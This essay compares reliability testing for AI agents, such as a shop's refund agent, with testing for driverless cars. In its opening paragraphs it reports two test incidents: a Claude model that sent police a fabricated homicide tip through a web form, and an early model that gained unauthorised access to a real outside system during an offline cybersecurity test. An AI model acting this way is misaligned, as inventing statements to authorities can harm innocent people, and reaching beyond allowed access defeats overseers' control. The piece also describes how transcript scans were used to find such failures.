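On 18 July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

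The form worked, so there was no error message. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they hadn't known about the tip before then. When they looked, they found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this case among several that had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right, but the spam label kept the tip from investigators, and neither the model nor the people running the test had anything to do with that label.

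Another incident took even longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the set that contained the incident, and staff came across that set only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

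A company with complete logs can therefore look for a failure months later and check whether it happened elsewhere, which is an advantage over a road where nobody was filming. But it still has to know which logs to search and what to look for. Both incidents happened in tests, at a company with far more resources for this work than a shop has.

### How much testing does each need?

Suppose the shop will accept one costly error in 10,000 refunds and gets 20,000 refund requests a month. A car company wants to show that its cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Its benchmark is the US rate used in the RAND calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

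| | Refund agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Test with no failures, for 95% confidence | 29,956 refunds | About 275 million miles |
| Time needed | About six weeks | About 16 months for Waymo's whole fleet |
| Failures expected if the true rate is exactly at the limit | 3 | 3 |
| Result of those failures | Three costly refund errors | Three deaths |

The third row is the same for both because the rule of three sets the size of each test, but the three failures would have very different consequences. The shop can even avoid those consequences by having staff issue the refunds during the test while the agent only proposes them. A car's software can also run silently while a person drives, but the test then shows what the software would have done at each moment, not how other drivers would have reacted.

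The car's standard is also far stricter for each job. Human driving causes about one death per 18 million five-mile trips, so at that rate the car's failure limit is about 1,800 times lower than the shop's, or a little over three extra nines of reliability. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, adding those nines would take roughly five to eight years, although he didn't specify which failures he was counting.

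This contrast depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can delete a hospital's records or change the dose on a prescription is much more like a self-driving car. The shop would also have to repeat its six-week test for each new model, so it would do better to replay old refunds through each new version and keep staff approval for large refunds.

### Which parts of the comparison hold?

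Karpathy is right to be unimpressed by demos. You could learn very little from a perfect ride in 2014 about the situations Waymo's cars still handled badly in 2026, and a pilot of 500 refunds with no errors is too small to tell whether an agent is 99.9% or 99.99% reliable.

The system also has to enforce its own limits. Koopman and Widen observe that safety engineers used to leave this to people, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless car has no one on board to make that decision. Similarly, a new clerk who receives a strange wholesale order will probably call a manager without being told to, but the shop has to build that call into an agent's software and test that it happens.

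Self-driving cars and AI agents both still involve people. Karpathy said of robotaxis that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. A company that doesn't count the hours its staff spend on handovers will overestimate both how much the agent saves and how well it would perform without help.

A fix can also fail, as Waymo's did with school buses. So when the shop corrects its handling of returns marked R7, it should test the correction on R7 returns that the developers haven't seen, and repeat the test after every update.
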